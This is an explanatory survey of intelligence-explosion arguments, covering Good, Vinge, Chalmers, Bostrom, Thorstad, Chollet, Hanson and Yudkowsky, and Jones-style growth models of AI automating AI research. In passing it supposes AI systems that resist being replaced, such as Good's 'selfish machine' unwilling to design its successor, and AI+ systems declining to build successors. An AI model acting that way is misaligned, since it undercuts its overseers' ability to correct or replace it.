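# The intelligence explosion, cloud-connected minds, and the claim of a break in human history

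## The claims and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would do more and more of the work of designing better AI systems, the better systems would do it faster, and advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. Some scientists and technologists expect such an event to end the ordinary course of human history, and many of them call the break "the singularity". A related idea is that people could keep up by connecting their brains to external computers, so that part of their thinking ran on machines. The best-known version is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's proposal to link the brain to cloud computing.

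Writers on the subject consider two routes to greater-than-human intelligence: machines that improve machines, and people who extend their own thinking. The statistician I. J. Good described the machine route in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines. Talk of a "singularity" is older. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recorded a conversation about accelerating technology in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, used the word.

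The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of this because it only plays chess. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human work, though usage of the term varies a good deal. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. A summer 2026 Axios news report, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that can repeatedly help build stronger successors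 with minimal human guidance, and notes that the industry has not achieved it. An AI company could therefore meet Ord's definition today without meeting the one in Axios.

An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a page by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The page summarises a paper by more than 20 researchers. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

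AI could accelerate its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or expanding chip production. The research group Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expects AI to automate the software work first. Software improvements also take effect soonest, because they require training a new model, while expanding chip production requires building new factories. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, with hardware held constant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this plausible, while many advocates express more confidence.

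### Vinge's essay of 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made "singularity" a common term, covered both routes. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might grow so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Finally, biologists might learn how to improve the human intellect.

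All of these except the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away. He chose fixed years deliberately, after citing a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

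He argued by analogy for what would follow. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tries things out in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would, he reasoned, leave the human past as far behind as humans have left other animals, and would create still more intelligent minds even faster. He concluded that the event is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", but admitted that for the weeks after it he had "only analogies to point to".

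Vinge also separated two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is human-like but faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand dog years, for example, might never reach a human insight. His claim that prediction fails depends mostly on strong superhumanity, because a faster human mind would still reason in ways that people recognise.

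Vinge explained specifically how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop on machine thinking, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that in that case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and no runaway would ever start.

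Vinge thought the human route, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely easier than AI because it builds on a mind that already works. He counted everyday tools as a beginning. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he remarked, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He was more guarded about direct links to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision, and adding a channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder. Vinge had hoped to find intelligence amplification safer than AI but could not conclude that it was, partly because a reader of his draft pointed out that amplified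 individuals could form "a rather sinister elite".

### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007 the word "singularity" had several meanings. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, to which Kurzweil belongs, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision.

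Vinge uses "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a limit on what people can foresee. On this view, once technology improves on human intelligence, the future differs in kind from anything before it. In the strong form of the claim, nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its next move would have to play at its level.

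The third school is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with brain–computer interfaces could also create this loop if they used their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence.

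Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is forecasting past the point after which Vinge thought forecasting was impossible. They are also assuming that human engineers would still set the pace of progress in a period when, on Good's account, machines would set it. A smooth historical trend may therefore be good evidence for accelerating change but also evidence against an intelligence explosion.

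The ambiguity matters in practice because AI executives now use the word to describe the present. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk as agreeing, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "The singularity is here", in a lecture that Clark (2026) printed in *Import AI 477*. He quoted Vinge's sentence about discarded models, but went on to describe a faster pace of science and technology and told the economists in the room what benefits to expect from it. Those benefits would be hard to forecast if he meant a singularity beyond which prediction fails. Less than three weeks earlier, Clark, Hinton, Bengio and others had written in a paper that the intelligence explosion had not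 begun and that the newest systems were probably approaching the turning point, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Both statements can be true because they use different senses of the word.

### Five claims of rising strength

A person who predicts an intelligence explosion may be asserting any of the following.

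1. AI speeds up AI research. Researchers get more done with AI systems than they would without them.
2. The speed-up sustains itself. Faster research yields better systems, and these speed research up again by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
3. Years of progress fit into months.
4. Growth heads towards a vertical asymptote, a fixed date before which the curve climbs past every finite level.
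5. Human history breaks with its past.

Observers disagree even about what claim 1 amounts to. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology and security centre at Georgetown University, reports that some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in AI researchers' current use of AI, while others compare it to the switch from paper to digital spreadsheets. Digital spreadsheets made accountants faster but did not make the next spreadsheet better, so they supported nothing like claim 2. Even a real feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. With compound interest, for example, interest earns further interest, but the money still grows by the same percentage every year. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* therefore examines when feedback loops in general produce accelerating growth before it turns to AI.

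On claim 3, researchers in a paper described by Exame estimate that, if nothing holds the process back, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's research would take about five weeks. Claim 3 does not require claim 2, because a single tenfold speed-up that then stayed constant would also compress years of research into months. Nor does claim 2 guarantee claim 3, since a self-sustaining speed-up could build too slowly ever to have that effect. The five claims become progressively bolder, but not every claim depends on the one before it.

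Whether claim 5 holds depends on what counts as a break. A discontinuity can be a sudden jump above the earlier trend, a lasting rise in the rate of growth, or growth past every finite level before a fixed date. Only the last requires the asymptote in claim 4. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. That would be a break by most standards, but it concerns the whole of science, while claims 1 to 3 concern only AI. Axios notes that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to build expertise.

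### Four shapes of growth

People often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast", which hides the difference between claims 3 and 4. Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. All four of these invented curves fit those two values.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
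| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here 0.5. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, here by two every two years. In the faster-than-exponential column, the number of doublings in each two-year period doubles, from one in the first period to two, then four, then eight. Its values become enormous but are finite on every date.

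The asymptotic column follows a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years. After *t* years, computer speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting speed, which has no finite value at *t* = 4.

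Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The serious form of claim 4 is that a curve with a vertical asymptote fits better than an exponential for a substantial stretch, until some limit takes over. Even this is a demanding claim, because improvements to AI arrive in steps. If each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, so there is no asymptote, however large the gain per trip. Training a large model currently takes three months or more, according to Exame. In Ord's analysis, an accelerating loop leads by default to growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

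The shape of a curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed unit for intelligence in general.

### What evidence can bear on each claim

Controlled tests, in which AI systems attempt research tasks or people work with and without AI, can establish claim 1 for the tasks in question. Measurements inside AI companies can extend it to everyday work, though the companies are reporting on themselves. Claim 2 also requires a record across several generations of systems and a mathematical model of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The think tank IFP reached a similar conclusion in 2026, finding empirical support for rapid progress towards automated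 AI research but a poorer understanding of how much acceleration would follow. Measures of AI progress would show directly if claim 3 came true, but until then the case for it rests on models and extrapolation. No series of measurements could prove claim 4, because every reading is finite and, as the table's third year suggests, the rival curves stay close together until late. Mathematics can establish what an asymptote would require, and physical limits can rule one out. Claim 5 can be compared with economic history, which includes earlier changes in the rate of growth and delays before new technologies spread. Surveys show what informed people expect but are weak evidence about whether those people are right. Brain-implant studies address the separate question of how much information can pass between a brain and a computer, and therefore whether people could keep pace by the human route.

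## The philosophical argument and its critics

### Good's argument

I. J. Good (1965) argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper is mostly about how groups of nerve cells might represent meaning, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His argument has four steps.

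1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

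Step 3 is ambiguous because "better" could mean better than human designs or better than the machine itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers showed how the first leads to the second. A machine that out-designs every person can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best they can design, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

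Step 4 requires more than an endless series of improvements, because such a series can still level off, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. The improvements also have to be large enough, and Good's four steps include no claim about their size.

Good had already considered ways the process might stall. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought this unlikely. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain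 size would have insoluble problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do. He added that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent would have to reject a particular premise. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

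- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he defends a much slower timeline than most advocates predict. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", a term explained below.

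Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He defined intelligence here by behaviour alone, so a machine could qualify whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

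The extension premise depends on whether people first build AI with an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarked, better sex does not produce smarter babies. Making a brain simulation more faithful would not make it smarter either. But people can probably improve a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expected that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process could produce it.

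The amplification premise adds a minimum size for each improvement to Good's argument. If δ is the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its designer, and every machine can design another that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough generations will produce AI++. This requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a system 10% more intelligent than another must be at least 10% better at designing intelligent systems, and likewise for gains of any other size. He considered it the argument's most crucial assumption. It only has to hold for one family of designs, over a limited run of perhaps a hundred generations.

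Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational: people might refuse to build AI+ or forcibly prevent others from doing so, and AI+ systems might decline to build successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

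A defeater leaves the proportionality thesis intact, but Chalmers also described structural obstacles, which could make the thesis itself fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might not be quite clever enough to start the process, or returns might diminish. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit, and he considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

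### A worked example

Suppose human designers score 100 on an invented scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. Each machine then designs the next. Each gain might be 1.1 times the one before it (10 points, then 11, then 12.1) or 0.9 times (10 points, then 9, then 8.1).

| Machine | Score if the multiple is 1.1 | Score if the multiple is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 110 |
| 2nd | 121 | 119 |
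| 3rd | 133 | 127 |
| 10th | 259 | 165 |
| 25th | 1,083 | 193 |
| 49th | 10,672 | 199 |
| 100th | about 1.4 million | just under 200 |

With a multiple of 1.1, the 49th machine passes a hundred times the human score, which Chalmers suggested as one possible threshold for superintelligence. With a multiple of 0.9, the gains continue forever but their total stays below 100 points, so no machine reaches 200. With a multiple of 1, every gain is 10 points, and it takes 990 machines to reach a hundred times the human score.

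Good's first three steps are true in both columns, because every machine designs a better one. Only the 1.1 column satisfies the proportionality thesis, since each machine there scores 10% more than its designer and can design one that scores 10% more again. In the 0.9 column, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people, but its best design, at 119, is only about 8% better than people's best design, at 110. The columns are hard to tell apart at first, because the second machines' scores differ by only 2 points.

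The table doesn't show how long each step takes. If each machine takes as long to develop as the last, a multiple of 1.1 gives steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if the machines also work faster, and Chalmers pointed out that gains in speed and gains in intelligence are logically separate. Speed could also partly make up for the shrinking gains in the 0.9 column, since machines that never reach twice the human score could still do research far more quickly than people do.

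### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom replaced separate generations with a continuous rate:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom called a take-off from human level to superintelligence "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months or years. Optimization power divided by recalcitrance would have to rise about 550-fold for eighteen months of progress to fit into one day.

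People supply the effort at first. Once an AI system does most of the work, its effort grows with its own intelligence, *I*, and everything then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and growth is linear.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and may be quite slow.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*² and the curve has a vertical asymptote.

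Bostrom used the case in which recalcitrance falls. He supposed that a constant amount of human effort had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus advances in software. For constant effort to produce that exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as 1/*I*. Once the system adds its own effort, the first doubling in Bostrom's model takes 7.5 months, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Those figures follow if the system initially contributes as much effort as its human developers. With both contributions initially set at 1, the growth rate is proportional to *I* × (1 + *I*), where (1 + *I*) is the total effort and the other *I* comes from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant instead,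 with the same starting speed, the thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years.

Thorstad objected that Bostrom had misread the history. Chip companies kept Moore's law going by greatly increasing their research effort, so effort was not constant and recalcitrance was rising. Doubling the number of transistors also does not mean doubling intelligence.

Bostrom also gave five specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers who had simulated one human brain could quickly improve the simulation. A system could absorb a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress. It could run on more or better hardware. The software might lack only a single clever insight. And a system whose general reasoning became good enough might apply it to its own design. Thorstad found the simulation, text and hardware scenarios plausible but saw no reason to think they would produce large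 gains for long. He thought the insight and general-reasoning scenarios merely restated the hope of an explosion.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the book, also thought the case for a faster take-off was weak. Unused stocks of hardware and text can each provide only a single boost, and developers had probably used up much of both already. Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on rising effort. His formula makes this clear, but it is close to a definition of its own terms and does not predict how either will change. Thorstad's evidence is also incomplete because it mainly concerns chips, and software could become harder to improve at a different rate.

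### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Earlier critics usually attacked the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach the human level soon. Thorstad accepted both the concept and the timeline for the sake of argument. He gave five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude.

Thorstad gives sustained explosive growth a low starting probability, and asks for strong evidence before raising it, because very fast growth is common for a while but rarely lasts. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. One reply is that the starting probability depends on the exact claim. A curve that approached infinity would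 be extraordinary, but Toby Ord's 2026 analysis found that an accelerating loop does not have to produce one. An explosion that ends after a few years of compressed progress also requires much less than unlimited growth.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argued that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Defenders of an intelligence explosion mostly accept this, and Thorstad acknowledged that some of them build it into their models. In Bostrom's terms, progress can accelerate despite rising recalcitrance, or difficulty, if effort rises faster. If difficulty doubles while effort quadruples, progress becomes twice as fast. Forethought's 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion takes this approach, so the dispute is over whether effort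 would rise faster than difficulty.

**One slow step can limit overall speed.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. Mines, chip factories and power plants take time to build, and Thorstad found it implausible that they would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against a take-off in days, but a much weaker one against the milder claim that years of progress could fit into months, since a tenfold speed-up would be enough for that. Forethought's scenario also assumes no new hardware, so it does not depend on building factories, though the experiments that AI researchers run on existing hardware still take time.

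**Physical limits exist.** The smallest transistors are about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing them more closely creates heat that is hard to remove. Chalmers had already accepted that physics imposes limits, but saw little reason to think human thinking is near them. If the limits are far above the human level, they would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but they are little evidence about whether one would begin.

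**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cited a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He also pointed out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

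Thorstad's figure for transistors counts against anyone who treats hardware as a measure of intelligence. The chess result is less clear, because it depends on the logarithmic Elo scale. Chalmers had already noticed that any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. Thorstad replied that advocates should supply a suitable measure themselves, and as of 2024 he thought they had not.

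Given these doubts, Thorstad argued that the burden of proof falls on the advocates and that Chalmers had not met it. Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability had let Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement. He also doubted that it supports the thesis even in this one case. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the machines he designed may have been unable to design anything, in which case he had not passed any design ability on to them.

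The criticism of the Turing example succeeds and leaves the proportionality thesis without direct support, but it does not show that the thesis is false. Thorstad went further, writing that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he relied heavily on his low starting probability. He was also criticizing the most ambitious version of the idea, and set aside weaker economic claims about AI as contentious but worth serious consideration. A loop that compressed several years of AI research into months and then hit a bottleneck would be consistent with all five of his reasons.

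### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether in a 2017 essay. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary, in which Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He described the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that the environment is currently what limits human intelligence, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

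Chollet also made an empirical argument, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes. He reasoned that a single human brain must be unable to design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions that have existed has done so. But an intelligence explosion does not need a single brain to do this. Large research communities build AI systems, using tools and knowledge from earlier generations. If intelligence resides mostly in a civilisation, the relevant question is whether a large population of AI systems, with its own shared tools and records, could improve itself.

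The essay drew several rebuttals, including *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) from MIRI, which had published Yudkowsky's account of the three schools. According to the blogger aqsalose in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, critics commonly complained that Chollet exaggerated how far intelligence is tied to particular situations. Human brains evolved among foragers and now do particle physics, which suggests that some of their ability carries over to new surroundings. A chimpanzee raised in a human home with the same books and teachers as a child does not learn physics, so ability depends heavily on the brain as well as the environment.

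Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet accepted that systems can recursively improve themselves but said that this does not typically lead to an explosion. He argued that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck, and he gave science as an example. As with Thorstad's similar argument, one can reply that a new bottleneck limits the speed-up without necessarily cancelling it. How much it limits AI research depends on how much of that research has to wait for experiments, hardware or people.

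### What if intelligence is not one quantity?

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all wrote as if intelligence could be placed on a single scale. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but by comparison with humans and mice, which assumes that there is something to compare.

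Chalmers answered the objection by restating the argument without mentioning intelligence. His version uses two abilities, *G* and *H*. Systems with more *G* must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more *G*. Programming ability might be an example. *H* is an ability, such as doing science, that people care about for other reasons, and it must rise when *G* rises by enough. If people can create systems with more *G* than they have, then both *G* and *H* explode.

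This version doesn't need a single scale, but an explosion in programming ability might not bring much progress in medicine, diplomacy or anything else that depends on slow experiments or on other people. Chalmers called such failures correlation obstacles. He thought scientific ability was more likely than happiness to rise along with self-amplifying abilities. He also suspected, though he had no measurements to show it, that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting.

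Chollet later made a related objection, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system converts experience into skill, and this efficiency has an optimum near which further improvements hardly matter. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong otherwise. Even if an optimum exists, the objection only works if humans are already close to it. Speed, memory and the number of copies could also still grow, and all of these affect how much research gets done.

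### One project or many?

In 2008, on a blog they both wrote for, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. The collected exchange also includes contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders claim to have a set of tools so good at improving one another that, after a period of secret development, the company will be able to take over most industries. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe them. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his laboratory never came close to dominating the economy.

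Hanson concluded from cases like this that a leader seldom gets far ahead, because innovation consists mostly of many small contributions and competitors copy, buy or license one another's advances. He expected AI to depend more on large stores of accumulated knowledge than on a few brilliant insights into design. He thought the whole economy might shift to a much faster rate of growth, as it had with farming and industry, but he expected many participants to share in that growth.

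Yudkowsky expected a sharp, local jump in AI capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His main example was the human brain. It has much in common with the chimpanzee brain, yet the differences gave humans abilities that no other species could copy or trade for. *Surprised by Brains* describes two imaginary observers who know only the earlier history of life and argue about what humans with language might achieve. A sceptic who relied on past trends would have badly underestimated them. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to rewrite its own code would be a comparable break, because the system making the improvements would itself improve.

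Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about method. Hanson wanted to rely on generalisations already tested against many past cases, while Yudkowsky thought a truly new process had to be understood through its own causes. Hanson's approach can fail when the causes behind a past pattern change, and Yudkowsky's depends on a causal account of something that has never happened, which is easy to get wrong.

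Since then, leading AI systems have come from several competing companies with enormous computing budgets, often building on one another's published ideas. This looks more like Hanson's picture than like a small team with a decisive insight. It does not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expected the jump to happen once AI systems could improve themselves with little human help.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he identified the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a developer produces by putting more thought, from people or machines, into making better thinking machines. He examined evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and the history of computer chess, and acknowledged that much of it was open to different interpretations. He proposed that each side write down its assumed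 returns as a curve, so that others could check which curves the historical record ruled out. This brought him closer to Hanson's methods than he had been in 2008, and it turned Good's argument into a question about a quantity researchers could try to estimate.

### What reasoning alone can establish

Good's "unquestionably" and Chollet's "impossible" are both too strong. Good's argument needs a further assumption about the size of each gain. Chollet's conclusion does not follow from the dependence of intelligence on its surroundings, because those surroundings can improve too.

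Good's argument cannot establish the multiple in the worked example or how many generations it would last. Both depend on how hard AI research becomes and on how much of it AI systems can do, and neither of these is part of the meaning of "intelligence". The argument also cannot establish a date. Good's guesses of 1978 and the end of the twentieth century were both wrong, but this does not weaken his argument, because none of its steps involves a length of time.

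Careful argument may not resolve the disagreement. Someone who shares Thorstad's low starting probability and someone who shares Chalmers's sense that small gains in ability lead to large breakthroughs can agree on every logical step and still reach opposite conclusions. Evidence about the returns to AI research could change both their views.

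## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. The equation replaces the single multiple in the earlier worked example with two numbers that researchers can try to estimate from data: how much difference extra researchers make, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

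### The standard equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. If better code lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system, *A* has doubled. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The equation for how fast *A* rises is:

**dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · L^λ**

The constant *k* only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling their number would double the speed if λ were 1, but with λ = 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* reduces the percentage growth that a given workforce can achieve by about a quarter.

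As long as people do the research, better software does not add to *L*, and steady percentage growth in *A* requires an ever larger workforce. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a company needs about 59% more researchers after each doubling of *A* for the next doubling to take the same time.

Full automation links the two quantities. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growing workforce outruns the growing difficulty. Researchers usually express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. (Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*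 uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold.)

The table shows how long repeated doublings take when λ = 0.6, counted in multiples of the first doubling time.

| Doublings of *A* | Total improvement | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
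| 30 | about a billion-fold | 7.6 | 30 | 424 |
| no limit | infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

With r = 1.5 (β = 0.4), each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With r = 0.75 (β = 0.8), each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress never stops but gets steadily slower.

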